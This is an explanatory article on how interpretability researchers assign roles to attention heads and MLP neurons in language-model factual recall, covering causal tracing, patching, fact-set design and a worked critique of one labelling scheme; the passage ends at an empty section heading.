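# Labelling the roles of attention heads and MLP neurons in factual recall

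## What it means for a component to have a role in recalling a fact

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Given "Canada has the capital city of", a well-trained model ranks "Ottawa" as the most likely continuation. The prompt doesn't contain that name, so the association has to come from the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusted. Researchers call this factual recall, and it has become a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour through its internal computations.

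Studies of factual recall often end by labelling parts of the network, such as calling one attention head a "relation head" or one neuron "specific to Ottawa". A role label is a short description of what one part of the network does when the model recalls facts.

The Canada sentence comes from *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025), which followed ten kinds of fact through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers. Like most researchers in this area, they treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, here (Canada, has capital, Ottawa). In their terms, the SUBJECT positions hold "Canada", the END position holds the last piece of text before the answer ("of"), and the ANSWER positions hold "Ottawa". The model predicts each word at the position just before it, so it has to produce "Ottawa" at "of".

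### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on every token position has its own running sum of vectors, the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the arithmetic in these terms. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back:

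stream after the layer = stream before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

Nothing in this sum overwrites anything else, though a later component can cancel an earlier one by adding its opposite.

Attention heads are the only part of the network that moves information between positions, so anything the model has computed at "Canada" must pass through a head to reach "of". At "of", a head assigns a weight to every position up to and including "of", and the weights sum to one. It passes the vector at each of those positions through a fixed matrix and adds the weighted total to the stream at "of". The weights determine where the head attends and the matrix determines what it copies from there, so the two can vary separately. Two heads might both attend to "Canada", with one copying something about the country's language and the other something about its cities.

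The MLP layer (called a feed-forward network, or FFN, in many papers) works on each position separately. It has thousands of neurons, each with two vectors. The first detects a pattern, and the more closely the stream matches it, the higher the neuron's activation, *n*. The second, *v*, is the vector the neuron writes. Each neuron adds *n* × *v* to the stream, and the layer's output is the sum of these products. Only *n* changes from prompt to prompt. Many current models multiply a further gate into *n*, but the output is still a sum of this form.

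A component is an attention head, a whole MLP layer or a single MLP neuron, and any of these can have a role label. OLMo-7B has 1,024 attention heads alone.

After the last layer, the model compares the stream at "of" with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The dot product of the two is that token's score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the final stream is a sum, the score is a sum too. If *u* is the stored vector for "Ottawa", then, apart from a normalisation step that rescales the stream,

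logit of "Ottawa" = *u* · (token vector of "of") + Σ *u* · (output of each head at "of") + Σ *u* · (output of each MLP layer at "of")

So every component that writes at "of" has a computable share in the score of the answer.

### The three-step account and its revisions

Most later work starts from an account of recall developed in 2022 and 2023. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) contributed the first half in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using a method they named causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model answered "Seattle". In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the subject's token vectors, which lowered the probability of the right answer. In the last run, they repeated the corruption but restored the clean vector at one position and layer, to see how much of the probability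 returned.

Over 1,000 facts, corruption lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15 at the subject's last token raised it by 8.7 points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall properties of the subject while the model processes its last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt.

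Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied recall using about 1,200 facts each for GPT-2 and GPT-J. On their account, recall begins when early MLP layers enrich the representation of the subject. They examined the last subject token because it is the only subject token that can attend to the whole name ("nea", if the tokens are "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea"). They translated the vector there into its 50 highest-scoring vocabulary tokens and measured what share of these occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rises through the layers to nearly half; for "Iron Man" the tokens include "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Zeroing the early MLP outputs, ten layers at a time, cut the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

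Next, information about the relation reaches the last position, and then heads in the upper layers extract the answer from the enriched subject. Geva and colleagues found evidence for this order by stopping the last position from attending to chosen tokens over a window of layers. Blocking the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, the attention output of at least one layer had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. The same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the enriched subject vector, so the heads did more than pass on a finished result.

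In the running example, early MLP layers add many facts about Canada at "Canada", and information from the words "capital city" reaches "of". A later head then attends from "of" back to "Canada" and copies out "Ottawa".

Later experiments have kept this outline but revised most of its details. For example, extraction now looks less like a single lookup. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) worked mainly on Pythia-2.8b and found several kinds of component that each raise the correct answer's logit somewhat, and the model adds these contributions together. In a prompt like "Germany has capital city", subject heads attend to "Germany" and raise the logits of tokens connected with the country. Relation heads attend to "has capital city" and raise the logits of capitals in general, including London and Rome as well as Berlin. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers also raise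 many capitals. Most of these mechanisms could not complete the prompt alone, but Berlin gets the highest total because their contributions overlap on it.

Enrichment varies by model family. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, extended causal tracing to 17 models. In GPT and LLaMA models, the effect peaked in early MLP layers, as usual, but in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, it peaked in early attention layers. The evidence is somewhat mixed. When the researchers held those attention layers in their corrupted state, the effect hardly fell, which they attribute to a weakness of that test. A harsher intervention, zeroing outputs over five consecutive layers, again pointed to attention.

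The biggest revision to the older account challenges the idea that a fact has one location. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for sets of layers that the subject's vector must pass through before the model can answer, where no layer in the set could be removed. They sent the vector through only those layers and filled the skipped ones with activations from a prompt about someone else (for example, Bill Gates instead of Angela Merkel). The vector was ready early, on average by layer 4.61 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 7.97 in Qwen3 8B, which agrees with the older account. But it usually needed several layers, often with gaps between them. In 80.1% of the LLaMA cases and 82.7% of the Qwen cases, a second set of layers, longer and deeper, also worked. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in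 specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". They leave open whether a model ever uses the second set without intervention.

### Active, writing, needed

Labelling a head a "capital-city head" may mean that the head is active when the model recalls capitals, that its output pushes the prediction towards the right capital, or that the model fails to recall capitals without it. Each of these claims needs different evidence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between what causes a component to activate and what happens after it does, and treats any description of either as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also separates the corresponding methods, which are measures of magnitude, projections onto the vocabulary, and causal attribution.

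Activity is the easiest of the three to establish. One records a component's activation, or the size of its output, over many prompts. These must include prompts without the fact, because a head that is active on every prompt will also be active on those with the fact. Hakimi and colleagues use a method close to this, called information flow routes, which traces back from a prediction and keeps the components whose outputs lie closest to the sums they feed into. They then sort components into general, entity, relation-answer and fact-answer roles by how often, and at which tokens, each one appears in the routes. A component in a route supplies a good part of some sum on the way to the prediction, but its presence there does not show which token that part favours.

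The usual evidence that a component pushes towards the answer is direct logit attribution, the dot product of the component's output with the answer's stored vector. This is the component's own term in the sum for "Ottawa" above. A positive value is weak evidence on its own, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The push towards "Ottawa" has to be measured relative to a rival answer, and the choice of rival can decide the result. A relation head of the kind Chughtai and colleagues describe would favour "Ottawa" over "Toronto", which is not a capital, but do little to favour it over "Paris". A head can also be active without pushing usefully towards the answer. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of the subject heads they describe still raises the logit for "basketball".

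Direct logit attribution also misses indirect effects. The MLP layers that enrich "Canada" write into the residual stream at "Canada", while the prediction comes from the stream at "of". Their outputs there have no term in the sum, however much the answer depends on them.

Experimenters must intervene on a component to show that recall needs it. In ablation, they remove the component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts, and check whether the model still gives the same answer. In activation patching, they replace the component's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. For example, they can insert an activation from "France has the capital city of" into the Canada prompt and check whether the model's answer shifts from "Ottawa" towards "Paris".

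Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that the direction of a patch determines what it tests. Replacing an activation in an intact prompt with one from another prompt tests whether the original was necessary for the answer, while restoring the original activation in a corrupted prompt tests whether it is sufficient to recover the answer. Neither result implies the other. Causal tracing, which restores activations, therefore gave evidence of sufficiency, whereas Geva and colleagues' blocking experiments gave evidence of necessity. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts, so a swap between Canada and France will miss any component that registers only that the answer should be a capital. A component can also look unnecessary because later ones compensate for its loss, which researchers call self-repair.

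In real models, one of the three claims can be true of a component when another is not. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) describes a head in layer 11 that writes against the correct answer when the model has to infer a rule from examples. Zeroing the head lowered the correct word's score in an antonym task, so the head had been helping there. Zeroing it had only a small effect on country–capital answers. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) studies hostname-to-IP-address lookup, a task related to factual recall. It ranks neurons by information gain, which is a correlational measure, and separately by ablation. The two rankings agreed on the responsible neuron in one model out of five.

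Showing that a component is necessary for recalling a fact is not enough to support a label that names an operation. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) tests attention heads in four steps: whether removing the head does selective damage, whether a simple classifier can read the supposed role from its activation, whether restoring that activation repairs the damage, and whether moving the activation into a different prompt moves the operation with it. Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the next.

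### What people want the labels for

How much evidence a label needs depends on how it will be used. Sharkey and colleagues list several goals for this kind of research, including monitoring models, editing them and predicting how they will act in unfamiliar situations. A researcher who wants a first map of a network can learn a lot from activity alone. Someone trying to correct a model that gives Toronto as the capital of Canada needs more evidence, because the error might arise while the model adds information to its representation of "Canada" or later, when attention heads select from that information, and each case needs a different repair.

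Researchers have tested the value of localisation most directly by editing models. Meng and colleagues followed their tracing work with ROME, which changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer so that, for example, the model places the Space Needle in Paris. On a benchmark of 10,000 records, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. They had chosen the layer using averaged tracing results, so the success seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in that layer.

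In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used 652 facts in GPT-J to test whether a fact is easier to edit at layers where its tracing effect is stronger. At layer 6, ROME's default in that model, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average score for installing the new answer was above 96% at every layer tested except the last.

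One explanation, from Hochman and colleagues, is that if computing an answer takes several steps, an edit can succeed by changing one necessary step, whether or not the fact is stored there. On that reading, someone could make the model name a new capital for Canada by editing a component that the answer depends on, without knowing where the model stores the old one.

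## Choosing the facts, the comparisons and the unit to label

Every role label implies a comparison, since a "capital-city head" has to behave differently on capitals than on other inputs. Those other inputs, which could be other facts about countries, other facts about cities or unrelated text, limit which labels the measurements can support.

### A grid of subjects and relations

A small grid, with subjects down the side and relations along the top, is enough to separate the main labels.

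| | has the capital | is on the continent | has the currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Canada** | Ottawa | North America | dollar |
| **France** | Paris | Europe | euro |
| **Egypt** | Cairo | Africa | pound |

A component that is active only along the Canada row probably responds to Canada, which makes it entity-selective. One that is active only down the capital column is probably tied to the relation. If it is active only where Canada meets capital, it may be tied to that one fact. A component that is active in all nine cells may take part in recalling facts generally, or it may be active on any text, and distinguishing these possibilities requires prompts from outside the grid.

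The prompts in the capital column come from a single template, so they share their wording as well as their relation. Their answers are also all cities. A paraphrase, such as "The seat of government of Canada is in", tests whether the wording matters. Another relation with cities as answers, such as the headquarters of companies, tests whether the type of answer matters. The grid already controls for the type of subject, because the other two columns use the same countries.

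A component that is active in only one cell, such as the capital of France, could be tied to the fact or just to the word "Paris". A second fact with the same answer, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, helps separate the two. If the component is active on both facts, that suggests it is tied to the answer, whereas activity on the first alone suggests it is tied to the fact. Adding a landmark in another city, such as the Space Needle in Seattle, helps check whether the component is active for any landmark. The rest of the France row helps check whether it responds to anything French.

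Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, applied a version of this grid to GPT-2 small, using 47 subjects that each appear in at least three relations. They patched each component's output at the last token from a donor prompt that shared the relation, the subject or neither. They squared the resulting change in the logit gap between the right answer and a wrong one, averaged it over prompts and divided by twice the gap's variance. If patching from a donor with the same relation changes the gap little, the component's output at the last token depends mostly on the relation.

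For the first MLP layer, the score was 0.214 when the donor shared neither the subject nor the relation, 0.172 when it shared the subject and 0.081 when it shared the relation. The pattern was reversed in attention layer 9, where sharing the subject cut the score from 0.067 to 0.014 and sharing the relation had little effect. Guo and colleagues describe the MLP layer as carrying a "relation frame", meaning that it is sensitive to the relation or to the template that expresses it. The template's wording is a serious alternative explanation here, because the input to such an early layer at the last position contains little besides the last token and what one attention layer has moved there.

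Few studies use a full grid of subjects and relations, because it is hard to fill the row for each subject. Chughtai and colleagues found it fairly easy to collect many facts for one relation, but models generally know few facts about any one subject. Models associate Michael Jordan very strongly with basketball, for example, and much more weakly with everything else.

### How three studies built their fact sets

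Hakimi and colleagues tried ten templates for each of their ten relations and kept the best one. They kept a fact only if the fully trained OLMo-7B gave the correct first token a probability above 75% and the second token (apparently the second most likely one) less than 10%. This left 160 facts, 12 to 20 per relation. They avoided prompts with two right answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", where both Paris and France would be correct. They also left out words that vary by region, like soccer and football, and subjects that contain their own answer, like the Leaning Tower of Pisa.

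These filters make it likely that the model is recalling a fact when it answers, but they also restrict the labels to facts it recalls with confidence. At most two of the relations in the set apply to any one kind of subject. For example, countries have a capital and an official language, and companies have a headquarters and a chief executive. The set therefore offers little basis for calling a component entity-selective, and the study's entity role instead means frequent activity at the subject and answer tokens of facts in general. Because each relation has only one template, its effect can't be separated from that of its wording. "General" also has a narrow meaning here, because Hakimi and colleagues scored only the tokens of these fact sentences.

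Repeated answers cause a further problem in some columns. The paper's entity counts imply that the 12 athletes in the sports relation play only four sports between them. A component tied to the word "basketball" would be active on several of the 12 facts, and a researcher could easily mistake it for one that handles the whole relation. That mistake can't arise in the capitals column, because every country has a different capital, but within the column a fact and its answer always occur together.

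Chughtai and colleagues worked around the shortage of rows by comparing possible outputs. For each prompt, they made a set *S* of other attributes of the subject and a set *R* of other answers to the relation. For "Germany has capital city", *S* includes "German", "Rhine" and "BMW", while *R* includes "London", "Rome" and "Canberra". GPT-4 drafted the lists and the researchers filtered them by hand. They could then measure how much a component raises the logits of the tokens in each set, so a single prompt gives a comparison along both the row and the column.

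The dataset has 106 prompts over ten relations. The researchers kept a prompt if the right answer was among the model's ten highest logits, which is a looser filter than the one for OLMo-7B. The right answer usually came first anyway. Some subjects appear under several relations, such as Machu Picchu and other landmarks, which appear under country, continent and city. The researchers tried to avoid attributes that a model could guess from the name alone, such as "male" from "Michael".

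This design separates subject heads from relation heads well, but it works less well when the two sets are close in meaning. For example, when the question is which country the Eiffel Tower is in, "Paris" counts as another attribute of the tower, but heads that handle "France" often handle "Paris" as well. The sets also cover only what a component writes, so they can't be used to tell which prompts activate it. A component that pushes strongly towards "Berlin" on the Germany prompt could be specific to that fact, or it could promote "Berlin" for other subjects too. Telling these apart requires a second fact with the answer "Berlin" and a different subject.

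In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond to a relation whatever the subject. They took 12 relations with more than 300 facts each from an existing dataset and set aside 50 facts per relation at random. To find the neurons, they used the remaining facts that the model answered correctly, and compared each relation's prompts with four times as many prompts from the other relations. Then they set the chosen neurons to zero and tested the model on the 50 held-out facts. No subject appears in both parts, so a drop in accuracy can't come from neurons that respond only to particular people or companies in the detection set.

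This comparison doesn't separate neurons that respond to the relation from neurons that respond to the kind of subject, because different relations in the set share hardly any subjects. A neuron that responds to any company would be more active on "The CEO of NVIDIA is" than on prompts about stars or landmarks. It would also seem to generalise, because the held-out facts for that relation are about companies too. Liu and colleagues checked for this by searching separately for neurons tied to 11 kinds of subject, using prompts like "Lincoln has a", in which the relation is uninformative. There was some overlap, for instance between the neurons for companies and those for chief executives, but most neurons were tied to either a relation or a kind of subject, not both.

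The relations don't share subjects, except for mother and father, which often involve the same celebrities. In the 7B model, the lists of 3,000 neurons for these two relations had 2,053 in common. The overlap alone doesn't show whether these neurons respond to parenthood or to those people. Liu and colleagues controlled better for wording by translating the held-out prompts into five other languages. Zeroing the neurons they had found in English still lowered accuracy in nearly all of those languages.

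The choice of relations can also affect how neat the labels look. According to *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), the range of answers a relation allows predicts how far its features concentrate in individual heads. Liu and colleagues suspect that fewer neurons are critical when a relation has few distinct answers. Studying only continents might therefore give a different impression of specialisation from studying only chief executives.

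### Heads, layers, neurons or learned features

Even when the facts are fixed, the labels depend on the size of the unit. Hakimi and colleagues assigned roles to 1,024 attention heads but only 32 MLP layers, because they lacked the computing resources to label individual neurons. They warn that the more components are grouped together, the more likely the group is to look general.

A layer can be active on almost every token even when each of its neurons is highly selective. If a layer has 10,000 neurons, each active on one token in 1,000 independently of the others, then ten will be active on an average token. Only about one token in 22,000 will have no active neurons.

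In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested the effect of unit size on six tasks, including arithmetic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top 10% of units by estimated effect on the answer, then looked for units that recurred in at least half of the examples. These recurring units made up a median of 88.6% of each example's selection when the units were heads and whole MLP layers, and 3.9% when they were single neurons.

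The larger units, heads and layers, also recurred across tasks. Removing those selected for one task reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing those selected for another. Neurons were much more specific to their task. A second method of estimating effects gave the same broad pattern, with a gap of 5.4 points for heads and layers, but it often picked different units. So a label like "general" partly reflects the size of the unit, and a neuron that seems specific to one fact may just be one that seldom recurs.

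The usual objection to labelling neurons is that many respond to several unrelated patterns, so researchers have trained additional networks to find better units. One such network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction, or feature, ideally represents one concept. However, an SAE requires extra training and only approximates the original vector.

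Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked whether features really give smaller circuits than neurons, where a circuit is a set of units that accounts for some behaviour. Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B: after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked the units by estimated effect, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activations. They scored the result by its faithfulness:

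faithfulness = (*m* with the circuit − *m* with nothing) / (*m* with the full model − *m* with nothing)

Here *m* is the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms, and "with nothing" means every unit is set to its average. If the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with nothing and 3.6 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9.

Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, matching SAE features. This was partly because they defined neurons differently. Many earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output vector, which add together the contributions of all its neurons. Arora and colleagues used each neuron's activation before that sum, the *n* in *n* × *v*, and got circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating effects closed the remaining gap with SAE features. They found similar results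 in two Gemma 2 models.

The definition also matters when reading other studies. Liu and colleagues count 835,584 "neurons" in the MLP layers of Llama-2-7B, but they include the output coordinates and count the two values that are multiplied to give a single *n* as two neurons.

Subject-verb agreement is a very different task from recalling a capital, so the figure of 200 neurons shouldn't be applied to facts. Arora and colleagues also traced a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 neurons with high scores. By hand, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) provides more direct evidence on facts. It tested whether SAE features could separate a city's country from its continent. Only one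 of three SAEs did as well as plain neurons, and none matched a feature trained for the task on labelled examples. Neurons are now a respectable default, and newer work such as *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) starts from them.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) gives a separate reason not to treat the attention head as a natural unit. It splits the weight matrices of a small four-layer model into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. The split was trained so that each token needs as few pieces as possible and removing any combination of the others changes the output little. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average position needed 205 of them. Most pieces in the attention layers had weight in several heads. If one operation is spread over several heads like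 this, each head's label will describe only a fragment of it.

This method is still far from replacing heads and neurons for work on facts. Braun and colleagues tested it on a model with 67 million parameters, about a hundredth of OLMo-7B's, and their detailed examples concern features such as emoticons and the position of the previous token. When they ran the model on only the pieces marked as needed, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The pieces gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders, which are learned features that imitate an MLP layer, but that advantage disappeared when both methods were trained with the same objective.

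It usually makes sense to label heads to study how information moves between positions, and neurons to study what an MLP layer contributes. Smaller units need more facts, though, because there are more of them that could match a pattern by chance. Suppose each unit has a 5% probability of being active on any given prompt, purely by chance. Its probability of being active on all three capitals in the grid above and on none of the other six prompts is 0.05³ × 0.95⁶, or about 1 in 11,000. We would then expect about 0.1 false "capital heads" among 1,024 heads, and 32 false "capital neurons" among 350,000 neurons, roughly the number in the largest model Li and Subramani studied. Requiring activity on three more capitals, held out from the search as in Liu and colleagues' design, would reduce the expected number of false capital neurons to 0.004.

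## Sorting components into general, entity, relation-answer and fact-answer roles

Hakimi and colleagues had to label 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers at 40 training checkpoints and in the finished model. That is too many to inspect by hand, so they used a fixed two-stage rule. The first stage traces which components took part in predicting each token of each fact sentence. The second counts how often each component took part, and at which tokens, and converts the counts into a single label. Anyone can rerun the rule and get the same labels, which is an advantage over judging heads by eye. But the labels also depend on details that have little to do with facts, such as sentence length.

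### Tracing a prediction backwards

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, developed the method for the first stage. They treat the model as a graph. Its nodes are the states of the residual stream, one for each token position after each attention layer and each MLP layer. Its edges are the vectors that add up to each state, namely whatever the heads or the MLP layer wrote there and the stream carried up from below. The method starts at the top of the network, at the position where the model makes its prediction, and works downwards:

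1. Take one state of the stream and list the vectors that add up to it.
2. Give each vector an importance between 0 and 1, so that the importances sum to 1.
3. Keep the vectors whose importance exceeds a cut-off, τ, and note which component wrote each of them.
4. Move to the states those vectors came from and repeat, down to the token vectors at the bottom.

For the prompt "Canada has the capital city of", tracing begins at "of", above the last layer. The stream there is the sum of two vectors, the output of the last MLP layer and the stream below it. That lower stream is the sum of 193 vectors, one from each of the 32 heads for each of the six positions it can attend to, plus the incoming stream. If a head's vector from "Canada" passes the cut-off, the head is added to the route and tracing continues at "Canada" as well as at "of".

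A head counts as active for a prediction if the route includes at least one of its vectors, at any position. So a head that works only at "Canada", perhaps by joining the pieces of a longer name, can be active for "Ottawa" without writing anything at "of".

Ferrando and Voita took their formula from an earlier method that multiplied scores along whole paths through the network, but they score only single steps, so the importances are local. With a cut-off of 0.03, a vector with importance 0.04 stays in the route even if the state it feeds into has an importance of only 0.04 to the final state. Multiplying the two would give the vector a 0.0016 share of the final state.

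The method also treats each attention weight as a fixed number, so a route shows what a head copied from "Canada" but not what made it attend there. Suppose an earlier component writes "capital city" information at "of", and this leads a later head to attend to "Canada". The method doesn't count this effect, so the earlier component enters the route only if its output also makes up a large enough part of the stream.

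### Scoring importance by distance

The importance of a vector depends on how close it lies to the sum it feeds into. If *y* is the sum and *z* is one of the vectors in it,

proximity(*z*, *y*) = max(‖*y*‖ − ‖*z* − *y*‖, 0)

importance(*z*, *y*) = proximity(*z*, *y*) / total proximity of all the vectors in the sum

Here ‖ ‖ is the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates.

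The vectors (3, 1) and (1, −1) add up to (4, 0), which has a norm of 4. The first vector differs from the sum by (−1, 1), a distance of 2, so its proximity is 4 − 2 = 2. The second differs by (−3, −1), a distance of 4, so its proximity is 0. The first vector has importance 1 and the second has importance 0, so the component that wrote the second is left out of the route.

Yet the second vector changed the result, because without it the sum would have been (3, 1). It supplied a quarter of the first coordinate and removed the second entirely. In each coordinate, a vector's score rises by the amount it adds in the direction of the final sum and falls by any amount that points the other way or overshoots. The vector (1, −1) gains 1 on the first coordinate and loses 1 on the second, so its score is 0. Components that erase information from the stream are likely to score low for this reason, even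 when the prediction depends on the erasure.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) introduced the formula in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* to rank the words of a text by their influence on a classifier. Earlier work had used the length of each vector, which can mislead when vectors cancel. For example, (5, 0), (−5, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (0, 1). The first two vectors are the longest but cancel out, and measuring by distance gives all the importance to the third. Ferrando and colleagues also argued that the vectors in the sum point in more varied directions than the stream vectors they come from, so a measure that ignores direction loses information. They chose the L1 distance because a few coordinates take on very large values, which dominate the Euclidean distance more, since it squares them.

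The formula was tested by deleting the highest-ranked words and recording how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For BERT on short film reviews, the average fall was 0.134 when words were ranked by vector length, 0.300 by Euclidean distance and 0.317 by L1 distance. Nearly all of the gain came from switching from length to distance. This is decent evidence that distance picks out influential words, but it doesn't test whether the formula picks out influential heads.

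The number of vectors in a sum also matters. The sum for an MLP layer has only two vectors, the layer's output and the incoming stream, so their average importance is 0.5. The attention sum at "of" has 193 vectors, so the average is about 0.005. Ferrando and Voita used cut-offs between 0.01 and 0.04. Many head vectors will fall below these cut-offs, while most MLP layers will exceed them. They note this imbalance and suggest separate cut-offs for heads and MLP layers as an option, but they didn't try it.

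### Four scores, one label

In the second stage, Hakimi and colleagues record a 1 if a component is in a token's route and a 0 if it isn't, then average these values in four ways.

| Score | Tokens included | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| General | every token of the sentence except the final full stop | all 160 facts |
| Entity | the subject and the answer | all 160 facts |
| Relation-answer | the answer | the facts of one relation |
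| Fact-answer | the answer | one fact |

Each average has two steps. For the general score, the first step computes the share of a sentence's tokens whose routes include the component, and the second averages these shares over the facts, so long and short sentences have equal weight.

The model has no useful context for predicting the first token of a sentence, so Hakimi and colleagues move the subject window one token to the right. In the Canada sentence, the entity score therefore uses the routes for "has" and "Ottawa", which start from the stream at "Canada" and "of" respectively.

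A head qualifies for a role if the matching score is above a threshold, θ, of 0.1. Most heads that qualify for a broad role will also qualify for narrower ones, so the last step is to subtract the broader sets from the narrower ones:

- general heads are all those that qualify as general;
- entity heads qualify as entity but not as general;
- relation-answer heads qualify as relation-answer but not as entity or general;
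- fact-answer heads qualify as fact-answer and for nothing broader.

All other components are "deactivated". For example, a head might have a general score of 0.05, an entity score of 0.12, a relation-answer score of 0.4 for capitals and a fact-answer score of 1 for Ottawa. It would be an entity head, because that is the broadest role it qualifies for.

The threshold θ is a share of tokens, whereas the cut-off τ in the tracing stage is a share of a vector sum. A head with an importance of only 0.05 in every route would still have a general score of 1. The paper uses θ for both and gives a value only for the role threshold, so anyone repeating the analysis will have to look for the tracing cut-off in the released code.

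In the finished model, 233 heads were general, 78 relation-answer and 99 fact-answer. In total, 423 of the 1,024 heads (41%) were active, which leaves 13 for the entity role. The other 601 were labelled "deactivated", which is a little strong because they might be active on other kinds of text. With a threshold of 0.1, a head qualifies for the fact-answer role if it appears just once in the route for an answer of fewer than ten tokens. So, assuming every answer was that short, none of the 601 heads appeared in the route for any of the 160 answers.

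For MLP layers, Hakimi and colleagues raised θ to 0.9. They cite Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà for this value, although that paper's method splits up the attention layer and doesn't score MLP layers. Some increase makes sense, because an MLP layer's sum has so few other terms. All 32 MLP layers contributed to answers, and most were general. The only label changes Hakimi and colleagues recorded between checkpoints were between general and relation-answer.

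### What the labels amount to in a short sentence

The formulas show which label a head with a known pattern of activity would get. The calculations below, which aren't in the paper, assume that each of the 160 sentences has seven tokens, like "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa", with one token for the subject and one for the answer. The head in the table appears only in routes for answer tokens.

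| Answers for which the head is active | General score | Entity score | Highest relation-answer score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fact in a relation of 17 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.059 | fact-answer |
| 2 facts in a relation of 17 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.118 | relation-answer |
| all 17 facts in one relation | 0.015 | 0.053 | 1 | relation-answer |
| all 34 facts in two such relations | 0.030 | 0.106 | 1 | entity |
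| all 160 facts | 0.143 | 0.5 | 1 | general |

The head in the bottom row takes part in recalling every fact and in nothing else, so someone looking for "recall heads" would want to find it. Its general score is 1/7, because the answer is one token in seven. That is high enough for the general label, which a head that is active on every token of any text also gets.

The entity label in the fourth row is also misleading. The head is active for the answers of two relations, such as foods and landmarks, but not for subjects. Its entity score is (34 × ½) / 160 = 0.106, since the answer makes up half of the subject and answer tokens. Readers will probably take "entity" to mean that the head handles names wherever they occur.

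A head that handles names everywhere can't get the entity label in sentences this short. Two of the seven tokens count towards both scores, so the general score is always at least two sevenths of the entity score. Any head with an entity score above 0.35 therefore has a general score above 0.1 and is labelled general. Only heads with entity scores between 0.1 and 0.35 can be labelled entity heads, which may help explain why there were just 13.

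The second and third rows give the same label to very different behaviour. A relation-answer head may be active for every capital or for only two of them. Two facts are enough in nine of the ten relations, but a head needs three in the tenth, company headquarters, because two of its 20 facts give a score of exactly 0.1. An MLP layer, with its threshold of 0.9, can miss one answer in a relation but not two. In a relation of 17 facts, "relation-answer" therefore means at least 2 answers for a head and at least 16 for an MLP layer, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

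The scheme can label a head "deactivated" even if it is active for most of the tokens in every sentence about a capital. For example, a head might be active for each of the five tokens in "has the capital city of", in all 19 capital facts, and for nothing else. Its general score would be (19 × 5/7) / 160 = 0.085. Its entity score would be (19 × ½) / 160 = 0.059, because "has" is the only one of the five tokens within the shifted subject window. Both scores are low and the head is never in the route for an answer, so it counts as deactivated.

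### Sentence length and wording

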